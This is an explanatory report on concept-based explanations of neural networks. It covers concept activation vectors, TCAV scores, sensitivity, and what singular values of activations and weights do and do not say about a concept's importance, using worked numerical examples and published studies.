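# Importance and probability scores for concepts in neural network explanations

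## What is a concept inside a network, and what can a number about it measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "zebra", through a long sequence of simple steps. Training adjusts the numbers, often many millions, that govern those steps until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides what any single number should stand for, so a network that labels zebras correctly comes with no explanation of how it does so. Concept-based explanation methods try to provide one in terms of properties people already have words for, such as "striped", "grass" or "wheel". They usually attach a number to each property. A large number for "striped" sometimes means that stripes matter to the output. It may also mean only that an observer with access to the network's inner values could tell striped things from other things,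 or that this particular picture has stripes in it.

### From pixels to a class score

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. In *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero. A layer is a set of units working in parallel, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. The activation of a layer is the vector of numbers it produces for one input. Each unit's value in that vector is also called an activation. In image networks, many layers apply the same small filter at every position of the picture, so a unit in such a layer produces a map of values, one per position.

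The final layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. A formula then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Concept scores mostly refer to the logit, since the probability of "zebra" can rise merely because the logit for "horse" has fallen.

The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to an activation is a list of rates, one for each unit. Each rate is how fast the logit changes when that unit's value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Because the network is non-linear, the rates generally differ from one photograph to the next.

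A network can be split into two parts at a chosen layer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into the activation a = h(x), and g turns that activation into the output. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the two parts the "feature extractor" and the "model head". The split marks where someone looks for concepts and doesn't change the network. Which concepts can be found there depends on h, and g determines how they affect the output.

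How well a concept can be recognised from a network's activations can depend on the layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found that a simple classifier could recognise colours with high accuracy from the activations of any layer in standard image-classification networks, while its accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose towards the later layers. Saying that a network represents "striped" is therefore shorthand for a claim about one of its layers.

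### Where the concept comes from

The simplest candidate for a concept is a single unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) tested this in image networks, using pictures in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, it set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions people had marked for each concept. The score was the intersection over union, which is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the data set. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This is a lenient criterion, since if the unit's regions and the marked regions each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough to pass.

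*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best example units shown reached an overlap score of only about 30%, and that in the network Bau and colleagues ranked as most interpretable, only a small fraction of units scored above 4% for any concept. The more serious complaint is that the score doesn't measure a unit's function. A unit may respond to wheels even if removing it doesn't change how the network handles them.

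Still, training can align some concepts with individual units, even when the network's accuracy does not require it. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a late layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units, a rotation of the activation space. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, although a predictor that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same outputs as before.

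For several years afterwards, many researchers thought units were a poor place to look for concepts, especially in language models, because one unit often responded to several unrelated things. Work from 2026 has reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the units in a language model's feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in one open model have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron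 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

None of this makes the whole computation easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron has a clear role, there may be far too many for a short list of concepts to cover.

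A concept can also be a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the units in a layer, rather than a single unit. This report calls such a direction a concept vector. Kim and colleagues proposed a way to find one from examples, which they illustrated with a zebra classifier and the concept "striped". They collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, run both sets through h, and keep the activations. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, which means finding a vector v and a constant b such that v · a + b is positive for the striped examples and negative for the others. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the groups and points to the striped side.

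The method requires no retraining of the network, and in one case 30 pictures per concept were enough. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, list support vector machines and logistic regression as ways to draw the boundary, along with a simpler method that skips the boundary and subtracts the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. The separation is seldom perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy at 80–95%. *FastCAV* (2025) uses this accuracy as the criterion for whether a model has sufficiently learned a concept at a given layer.

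In this construction, "striped" means whatever the first pile of photographs has and the second lacks. If the striped examples are mostly fabrics, the vector may point partly towards fabric.

The remaining route does without concept examples and lets the activations suggest the concepts. Take n photographs, often all of one class, and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A. Then look for a small number of vectors from which one can rebuild every row approximately, as a weighted sum:

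A ≈ U Vᵀ

The columns of V are the concept vectors. Each row of U holds one photograph's coefficients, the amounts of each vector in its activation. Fel and colleagues showed that the established methods all solve this problem, with different constraints on U and V. In K-means clustering, each photograph can use only one vector. In principal component analysis, the vectors must be at right angles to one another. In non-negative matrix factorization, no entry can be negative, so parts cannot cancel each other. A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients with a small network, and only a few of them can differ from zero.

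The choice of method affects both accuracy and stability. On one standard image network, averaged over ten classes, principal component analysis rebuilt the activations most accurately, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative factorization and 0.66 for k-means. But it was by far the least stable. It scored 0.38 on a measure of how much the vectors change when they are extracted from a different subset of the photographs, against 0.14 for non-negative factorization and 0.08 for k-means. Factorization also produces no names for the concepts, so a person has to look at the photographs with the largest coefficients and decide whether they share stripes, or perhaps only dry grass in the background.

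However a direction is found, it can mix several concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. A vector for "striped" is entangled with "red" if red pictures also have a larger dot product with it than pictures without red. Any score for "striped" then includes some of the effect of "red". Kim and colleagues had already found that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. They suggested making use of this by training "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed" instead of against random pictures. This sharpens the contrast between textures but doesn't correct for a colour that the striped examples happen to share.

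### Four questions about stripes

Suppose an explanation of the zebra classifier reads "striped: 0.9". The number could describe at least four things: how strongly the layer represents stripes, whether the zebra logit depends on them, whether this photograph contains them, or how certain we can be about any of these.

A layer with two units can show the difference between detecting a concept and measuring how sensitive the output is to it. Let the concept vector for "striped" be v = (0.8, 0.6), and let a photograph of a zebra produce the activation a = (5, 2). The activation along v is the dot product 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 5.2. If photographs without stripes typically give values near zero, this is good evidence that the photograph contains stripes. Suppose the predictor g computes the zebra logit as 2a₁ + a₂. Its gradient is (2, 1), so the logit's sensitivity to the concept, the rate at which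 it rises along v, is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. If g instead computes 3a₁ − 4a₂, the gradient is (3, −4) and the sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The activation along v is still 5.2, so the stripes are as easy to detect as before, but moving the activation along v no longer changes the zebra logit.

Real networks may well contain concepts like this, which are present in the activations but have little or no effect on the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards: a "grass" vector may be important for reconstructing the activations but contribute little to the label. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) relays the same warning about probes, the classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a property. Because a probe is trained separately from the network, it may pick up a correlation that the network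 does not use. High probe accuracy for "striped" is therefore evidence about h but not about g.

A less obvious mistake is the converse one, treating high sensitivity to a concept as evidence that the concept is present. A photograph of a plain brown horse contains no stripes, but the sensitivity of its zebra logit to "striped" may still be large and positive, because a small step towards stripes would raise that logit. Sensitivity measures only how the logit would respond to such a change.

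Sureness concerns how certain the other answers are, so it takes a different form for each. For the presence of a concept, it is the probability that this photograph contains stripes, given an activation of 5.2 along the vector. That activation is not itself a probability, and the classifier's 99% for "zebra" is not the probability that the photograph contains stripes. For importance, the question is whether repeating the measurement would give a similar score. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that the random photographs used to train a CAV differ from run to run, so an analyst may get a class-level score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next.

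The table groups some common scores by what they measure. Later sections explain four of them. The singular value here measures the spread of the activations along one direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs with positive sensitivity to the concept. Ablation removes a concept and measures the change in output. Calibrated probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

| Score | Question it answers | Scope |
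|---|---|---|
| Overlap of a unit with marked regions; accuracy of the classifier behind a CAV | How well does the layer represent "striped"? | Data set |
| Singular value | How widely do activations spread along this direction? | Data set |
| Sensitivity | Would the zebra logit respond to a small step towards "striped"? | One input |
| TCAV score | For what fraction of zebra photographs is that response positive? | Class |
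| Ablation effect | How much does the output change without "striped"? | One input, or an average |
| Activation along the concept vector | Does this photograph contain stripes? | One input |
| Calibrated probability | How sure is it that this photograph contains stripes? | One input |
| Significance test | Could a score this far from neutral be chance? | Usually a class |

### One photograph or the whole class

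The last column shows whether a score is local or global, a distinction that applies to all four questions. A local score concerns one input, and a global score concerns a class or a whole data set. Kim and colleagues wanted global scores because the usual alternative, a heat map of important pixels, covers one picture at a time and leaves the viewer to guess at the general pattern. A global score is usually computed from local ones, and the result can depend on how they are combined. Suppose that nine zebra photographs have a sensitivity of +0.1 to "striped" and a tenth has −5. The fraction with positive sensitivity is 0.9, which looks like strong support for stripes, but the average sensitivity is −0.41, which points the other way.

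Fel and colleagues instead broke global importance back down into local scores. For each photograph in a class, they found the concept with the highest local importance. A concept's prevalence is how often it comes first, and its reliability is how often the network correctly classifies the photographs in which it does. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90% of the photographs. A pile of round yellow objects was a much less reliable concept, since the network was right in only 40% of the photographs where it came first. The local scores also helped to explain individual errors, such as an orange that the network labelled a lemon because of its peel. A ranking for the whole class would have put peel texture at the top without showing that it also caused that mistake.

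## What does a singular value say about a concept's importance?

Singular value decomposition finds candidate concept vectors without any concept examples and gives each one a singular value, sorted from largest to smallest. These values measure how widely the data spread along each direction when the decomposition is applied to a layer's activations, and how strongly the layer amplifies each direction when it is applied to the layer's weights. Their order is not necessarily a ranking by importance, because a concept's effect on the output depends on both spread and amplification, and on what the rest of the network does with the result.

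### Spread in the data and amplification by a layer

Take the matrix A again, with one row of activations for each of n photographs, and subtract the average activation from every row. Singular value decomposition writes the centred matrix exactly as a sum:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in activation space. It has length one and is at right angles to all the others. Each uᵢ has one entry per photograph, and these vectors also have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The numbers σᵢ are the singular values, which are never negative. The activations of the n photographs along vᵢ are the entries of σᵢuᵢ, and their squares add up to σᵢ². The variance of the photographs along that direction is therefore

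λᵢ = σᵢ² / n

With 100 photographs, a singular value of 20 means a variance of 4. Principal component analysis is this same calculation. Its first direction is the one along which the photographs vary most, and each later direction has the largest variance among those perpendicular to the earlier ones.

A weight matrix W describes what a layer does to an activation a before any non-linear function, turning it into Wa. It has a decomposition of the same form:

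W = σ₁q₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …

An input equal to rᵢ produces the output σᵢqᵢ, so here the singular value is an amplification factor. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometrically. The matrix turns the sphere of all inputs of length one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the stretching factors along its axes. The calculation uses no photographs, so σᵢ measures how strongly the layer responds to an input along rᵢ, whether or not such inputs ever occur.

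The difference is clearest when a singular value is zero. For a weight matrix, this means that moving the input along rᵢ can't change that layer's result. For an activation matrix, it means only that the photographs in this data set do not differ along vᵢ; a new one might, and the output might then change a lot.

### What the order takes for granted

Singular values reflect variance only when the activations are centred. Suppose two units have the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1) on four photographs. Without centring, the singular values are 20 and 2, and the larger one belongs to the unit whose value is 10 in every photograph. After centring, that unit's singular value is 0 and the other unit's is still 2. In layers that replace negative sums with zero, most average activations are above zero, so the first component of an uncentred decomposition tends to be close to the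 average activation.

The order also depends on the scale of each unit, which the network's function does not determine. In such a layer, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes the unit's variance 100 times as large but leaves every output of the network the same. The order of the directions can therefore be reversed between two networks that compute the same function. Dividing every unit by its standard deviation removes this dependence, but it gives units that hardly vary the same influence as all the others.

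When two singular values are nearly equal, their singular vectors become unreliable. Suppose that two units have variances of 2.0 and 1.9 and are uncorrelated in one sample of photographs, so that the singular vectors lie along the units. If the next sample gives them a covariance of 0.05, the singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees. With variances of 100 and 1, the same covariance turns them by about 0.03 degrees. If the two singular values are exactly equal, every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of the two vectors fits equally well, and the software picks one pair arbitrarily. This may partly explain why principal components were the least stable concept vectors in the comparison by Fel and colleagues.

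Finally, singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, so they cannot all match a set of concepts whose directions are not. Suppose "striped" and "grass" are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.6, and their amounts vary independently across photographs, each with a variance of 1. The decomposition then returns neither of them. Its first direction points midway between the two, with a variance of 1.6, and its second points along the difference between them, with a variance of 0.4. Someone who looked at the photographs with the largest coefficients on the first direction would see striped animals on grass and might reasonably name it "savannah". The variance of 1.6 would be correct for that mixture, but not for either concept alone.

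### From activation variance to output variance

Even if every singular vector matched a concept perfectly, the singular value would still leave out how the output uses it. The simplest case is a linear readout, such as the final layer of a classifier, which computes a logit y = w · a + b with one weight in w for each unit. Write the centred activation as a sum over the singular vectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where cᵢ is the photograph's activation along vᵢ. The logit then differs from its average by

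(w · v₁)c₁ + (w · v₂)c₂ + …

Because the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular, the coefficients of different directions are uncorrelated across the photographs. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so

Var(y) = (w · v₁)²λ₁ + (w · v₂)²λ₂ + …

Direction i thus contributes (w · vᵢ)²λᵢ to the variance of the output. The singular value gives λᵢ but no information about w · vᵢ, because the decomposition does not use w.

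Here is a layer with one wide and one narrow direction:

| Direction | Activation variance | Readout weight w · vᵢ | Contribution to output variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05² × 100 = 0.25 | 6% |
| Narrow | 1 | 2 | 2² × 1 = 4 | 94% |

The wide direction accounts for 99% of the activation variance but about 6% of the output variance. An analyst who kept only this direction could rebuild the activations almost perfectly but would lose nearly all the variation in the logit between photographs. Completeness, or how well concept scores recover the predictions, can therefore be low even when the reconstruction is excellent.

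The order by singular value is correct if the readout weights are about equal. It is wrong when the weight on the narrow direction is larger by a factor that exceeds the ratio of the singular values. Here that factor is 40 and the ratio is 10.

The formula also has limits. In a non-linear network, the gradient takes the place of w and changes from one photograph to the next. Variance also measures only differences between photographs. If every zebra photograph contained the same amount of stripes, the variance along "striped" would be zero, however much the stripes added to each zebra logit. A measure based on variance within the class is therefore unsuited to explaining why a particular photograph has a high zebra logit.

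### A feature the network uses but barely shows

The example with 99% and 6% would matter little in practice if training always gave the most variance to whatever the output depends on most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training networks on several features that matter equally by design.

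In their basic experiment, a four-layer network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. One output must copy a single input, which is easy. Another must indicate whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1, which is hard. The two features are statistically independent, and the trained network gets both right on every test input. Each output is a linear readout of the same last layer of activations. To measure how strongly each feature is represented in that layer, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the centred activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of variance explained. According to the follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

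With a tenfold difference in variance, the final layer's weights on the hard feature must be about three times as large (the square root of ten) to give both logits the same spread. Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues reported in the 2024 paper that moving the activations along the direction associated with one feature could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input. The answer about the other feature changed only when the step was extremely large. The hard feature took smaller steps to flip, so in this network the output responded more strongly to a given step along the direction with less variance.

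They also showed that an analysis based on the largest singular values would miss the hard feature. When they kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Training on additional easy features moved the hard one into still later components. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem because they also learn by minimising squared reconstruction error, and reproducing high-variance features reduces that error more.

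Part of the difference arises because networks usually learn easy features first, and the features they learn first end up with more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The easy feature's share of the variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

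The rest of the gap is related to how many ways a network can compute a feature. It can copy an input in essentially one way, but it can check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one is 1 and that not both are, or it can check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the activations, and a regression on the final answer misses much of what the intermediate steps contribute. The 2024 study still found a gap when it either counted the variance due to every pattern of the relevant inputs or trained the hard feature first. When it did both, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed.

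The variance a feature explained also depended on other properties unrelated to its use. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, features that the network had to output earlier generally explained more variance than those it output later. The bias did not always favour easier features. In some image networks with shortcut connections between layers, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could also produce a slight bias towards the harder feature when combined with Adam, a common training algorithm.

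A system can compute systematically without any easily readable representation. Lampinen and colleagues prove this in the 2025 paper with the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns encrypted numbers into new ones that decrypt to exactly what the ordinary computation would have given. A simple decoder could not read the features from the encrypted numbers, although every later step depends on those features. The example is not evidence that trained networks work this way. The paper notes that the technique is too slow for many practical uses, which hints at one reason why networks tend towards simpler formats.

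A direction with high variance is a good place to start looking, since the easy feature in these experiments was real and did affect the output. A direction missing from the top of the list may matter just as much, but most such directions are irrelevant, so ignoring variance altogether would not help. If a network has two outputs and a linear final layer, the outputs depend on at most two directions in the last hidden layer, and directions perpendicular to both have no effect. To find the relevant directions, an analyst has to look at the readout as well as the activations.

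### Re-ranking directions by their effect

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) based a method on this point. They applied it mainly to Inception V3, an image classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

The method begins by averaging each unit's map over all positions, which gives a vector for each photograph with one number per unit. It collects these vectors in a matrix and computes the singular vectors. The description includes no centring step, so the singular values measure size around zero rather than variance. This matters less because the next step discards the order of the singular values.

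That step scores each direction by gradient times activation, which is the sensitivity to the direction times the activation along it. Graziani and colleagues combine the two because either can be large while the other is close to zero. In the two-unit layer from the previous section, the activation is a = (5, 2), the gradient is (2, 1) and the concept vector is v = (0.8, 0.6). The activation along v is 5.2 and the sensitivity is 2.2, so the score is 11.44. The perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8) scores 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. The two scores add up to 12, which is the logit 2a₁ + a₂ for this photograph.

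For image classifiers, however, the paper's formula reverses the order of operations. It multiplies activation and gradient unit by unit, averages over positions, and then projects the result onto the singular vector. In the example, the unit-by-unit products are (10, 2), and their projection onto v is 9.2 instead of 11.44. A more serious problem is that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since −v fits the activations as well as v. Reversing v leaves 11.44 unchanged, because both factors change sign, but it turns 9.2 into −9.2. As written, the formula could therefore move a direction from the top of a ranking to the bottom because the software returned −v instead of v. Ranking by absolute value would avoid this.

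To score a direction for one class, the method averages its effect over the photographs of that class, subtracts the average over photographs of all other classes, and divides by the standard deviation for those other photographs. The resulting z-score measures how unusual the direction's effect is for the class rather than how much the direction matters. A direction that adds 5 to the logit of every class gets a z-score of 0. A direction that adds 0.2 for zebras, and on average nothing for the other classes with a standard deviation of 0.05, gets a z-score of 4. This is a reasonable way to find what distinguishes zebras, but a list of the highest-scoring directions will leave out anything the classifier relies on equally for all classes.

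The last step is clustering, because a singular vector may mix several concepts. The method takes the photographs with the highest coefficients on a direction, groups them by the similarity of their activations, and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than five photographs. The average activation of each remaining group becomes a new concept vector. These vectors are no longer perpendicular to one another, and the z-score used to select the original direction does not automatically apply to them.

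The class "police van" shows why clustering is necessary. The direction with the highest z-score for this class responded to tyres and to the graphics on police vehicles, but also to the chests and paws of dogs. A person shown only vans would have had no reason to suspect that it responded to dogs. Clustering split it into one vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. Another direction split into separate vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Still, most singular vectors in the layer that Graziani and colleagues examined formed only one cluster, and fewer of them needed splitting than individual units did.

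To test whether people could understand the results, the researchers recruited 30 participants. In each of ten questions, participants saw four image regions highlighted for one concept and one for another, and had to find the odd one out. They chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also named concepts from three example images and then judged names that others had given. Agreement was above 91% on every question, though relatively lower for dog breeds. These results are good evidence that the highlighted regions look alike, but they don't show whether the classifier needs those regions.

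Graziani and colleagues tested how removing concepts affects a network's predictions. They first masked the pixels where a concept's map was strongest. With the five most important concepts masked, prediction accuracy degraded by at least 80% for 962 of the 1,000 classes. But masked images are unlike anything the network saw in training, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone could change the prediction. They therefore ran another test inside the network, setting to zero the weights belonging to the largest components of a concept vector (204 out of 2,048 for the class "lionfish"). Removing five concepts this way lowered test accuracy from 0.762 to 0.676, while zeroing random weights lowered it only to 0.734.

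The selected weights clearly mattered more than random ones, with a drop of 8.6 percentage points against 2.8. But zeroing weights is different from removing a direction. Removing v from an activation means subtracting the part that lies along v, which turns (5, 2) into (0.84, −1.12) in the two-unit example. The activation along v is then 0, and its value along the perpendicular direction remains 1.4. Zeroing the first unit, which has the larger component in v, gives (0, 2). That leaves 1.2 along v and changes the perpendicular value from 1.4 to −1.6, so part of the concept remains and something unrelated changes. The same concern applies to the real vectors. Across several layers, their cosine similarity with any single unit was below 0.5, so no unit accounted for more than a quarter of a vector's squared length.

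The comparison with random weights also doesn't show whether the new ranking is better than the old one. Random weights differ from the selected ones in many ways, perhaps including how active their units are. The most important missing control is to remove the directions with the highest z-scores in one run and those with the largest singular values in another.

### Amplification in the weights

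Working from weights avoids the need for a data set, which might be biased. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, extended the decomposition to image networks by flattening each filter into one row of a matrix. They took the singular vectors with the largest singular values as the features most important to the network, on the view that a feature must be amplified to survive from layer to layer. Davis Brown, a co-author, later reported that the top direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others. In one well-known network, it tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. A network trained on so many kinds of animals could plausibly amplify fur strongly, even though fur does little to tell one kind from another.

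More recent work looks at attention heads, the transformer components that copy information between tokens or image patches. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) presents SITH, a method for CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space so that a photograph lies close to its caption. In each head, an attention pattern controls which patches information comes from, and a value-output matrix determines what information is copied. SITH decomposes this matrix into singular values, each paired with a reading direction, which picks something out of the source patch, and a writing direction, which the head adds at the destination.

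Because CLIP's space also contains texts, the method can describe a writing direction as an approximate sum of a few text concepts with positive coefficients. It favours concepts that are related to one another. For the top direction of one head, it gave "pink red" a coefficient of 0.31 and "red telephone" 0.16, followed by three more reds. These coefficients are another kind of concept score. The 0.31 means that "pink red" is a large part of the direction's description, not that the colour matters to any classification.

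As for the singular value, Gentile and colleagues attach a caveat that follows from the algebra. For a source patch with activation a, the amount a head writes along direction i is

attention × σᵢ × (rᵢ · a)

where rᵢ is the reading direction. A singular value of 10 with an alignment rᵢ · a of 0.1 has less effect than a singular value of 2 with an alignment of 3. This is the same gap as with activations, seen from the other side: the decomposition of the weights leaves out the data, and the decomposition of the activations leaves out the readout.

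Editing singular values is one way to test whether these directions matter. On Waterbirds, a data set that places birds in front of the wrong habitat, the unedited model classified 73.5% of the pictures correctly, but only 47.9% in the group where it did worst. Gentile and colleagues asked a language model which directions had descriptions related to backgrounds, then set the singular values of those directions to zero. Overall accuracy rose to 82.7%, and accuracy in the worst group to 70.6%. Removing the same number of singular values at random lowered both figures slightly. The background directions had evidently made the predictions worse. The language model chose directions by their descriptions, not by the size of their singular values, so the experiment is better evidence for the descriptions than for any ranking by amplification.

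Gentile and colleagues also used SITH to study fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. They fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, found that the writing directions hardly moved, and concluded that fine-tuning mainly reweights features the model already has. Most singular vectors of the differences between the old and new weights matched the new task, with descriptions such as "alpine flowers" for the flower data. This match is more informative than the stability of the writing directions, because any small change to a matrix leaves singular vectors with well-separated singular values nearly in place.

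Singular values follow importance under some conditions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small artificial model in which they could observe the features directly. They specified which pairs of features an attention head should detect, then studied its query-key matrix, which determines how strongly the head attends from one token to another. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of graded importance, the singular vectors aligned with the features, and the singular values reflected how much attention each pair was meant to receive.

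Two properties of the set-up help to explain this. Every feature occurred equally often and with the same distribution of strengths, so the inputs gave no feature an advantage and differences in importance had to show up mainly in the weights. The relevant features also became nearly perpendicular, which is necessary for several features to each match their own singular vector. Franco and colleagues could not observe the features of real language models in this way, so they tested a consequence, that a few singular directions should account for most of an attention score. They found this in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models.

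A direction that a matrix amplifies strongly may still account for little of what a layer writes on ordinary text. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured how much of what each layer of the open model Gemma-2-2B writes lies along a given direction, beyond what a random direction would catch. For the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks, the top singular vectors of the whole matrix averaged 1.2% to 1.6% each in the layers they list. Directions from separate blocks of columns averaged 10.7% to 17.2% in all but the last of those layers. They conclude that a single decomposition summarises such a matrix poorly.

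The averages don't support that conclusion. The default settings yield 36 directions per matrix, and the shares of 36 perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100%, so their average can't exceed 2.8%. An average of 1.2% to 1.6% means that together they hold roughly 43% to 58% of what the layer writes, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Directions from separate blocks can overlap, so their shares can count the same output many times. On these figures, amplification is a fair guide to where the output of such a layer lies. Another finding by Manvi and Tajreen is a stronger objection to relying on weights alone. For two other types of matrix, the raw weights failed their tests because the network multiplies or mixes the matrix's output with something else before passing it on. The directions passed only after Manvi and Tajreen built these operations into the matrix using averages or a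 fit on real text, which brought back the data set that the method was meant to avoid.

None of this shows which directions a particular task needs. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied this in GPT-2 Small by giving each singular direction a multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained the multipliers to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On a task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model with about 9% of the directions left was right 70% of the time, compared with 79% for the full model. Its top prediction matched the full model's in 77% of cases. On a task about years, with about 5% of the directions left, the top predictions matched in only 33% of cases, so the reduced model isn't always a good copy.

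The directions selected in this way reproduced the model's predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values. Size is a poor guide to importance, as one attention head that matters for the sentence task shows. Its top singular direction responds to the first token of any text, with values more than 20 times as large as for later tokens. The seventh direction separates names from actions, and the twenty-eighth picks out names. The model may well need a marker for the first token, but a ranking by singular value would place that marker ahead of everything that concerns Mary and John.

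Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, likewise distinguish amplification from importance. They split the weight matrices of feed-forward blocks in the GPT-2 family into pairs, each with a "detector" that responds to a pattern in the input and an "effector" that determines what the block adds to the output. The decomposition requires no training and is orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network. They use a separate procedure to measure how much a pair contributes to a prediction through its direct causal effect.

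## How strongly does the output respond to a concept?

Sensitivity is the rate at which an output changes when the activation moves a small step along a concept vector. It is computed from the gradient, so it reflects what the rest of the network does with the concept, unlike scores based only on one layer's weights or the spread of activations. The TCAV score, the best-known way to summarize sensitivities for a whole class, uses only their signs. This makes it easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect and can be unstable when sensitivities are close to zero.

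### A small step towards "striped"

With a for the activation, g for the part of the network that turns it into the zebra logit, and v for a concept vector of length one, the sensitivity is

S = lim (g(a + εv) − g(a)) / ε = ∇g(a) · v, as ε goes to zero

This is a directional derivative. Kim and colleagues applied it to concepts when they introduced the CAV. The second equality saves computation because one gradient per photograph is enough for any number of concepts, and each further concept adds only a dot product.

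The vector needs a fixed length because doubling v doubles S. Even with vectors of length one, sensitivities to different concepts are hard to compare. If photographs differ by 10 units along "striped" but only by 0.5 along "dotted", a step of one unit is a tenth of the difference along "striped" but twice the difference along "dotted".

Sensitivity also describes only how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the activation along "striped" until both reach 3, and then stays flat. A photograph with an activation of 5.2 has a sensitivity of zero, although removing its stripes would lower the logit by 3. A low sensitivity can therefore mean that a concept is irrelevant, or that the photograph already has more than enough of it. Measures of how much a concept contributes, such as Sobol indices and Shapley values, use larger changes.

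### Counting the positive sensitivities

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs with a positive sensitivity, so a thousand photographs with a sensitivity of 0.001 each give a score of 1, and so do a thousand photographs with a sensitivity of 10. The score can also rank a concept lower when its sensitivities are mostly much larger. A concept with a sensitivity of 10 for 900 photographs and −0.001 for the other 100 scores 0.9, which is below the score of a concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for all 1,000. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity and that one could use a measure that takes size into account. One advantage of ignoring size is that the length of v and the scale of the logits don't affect the score.

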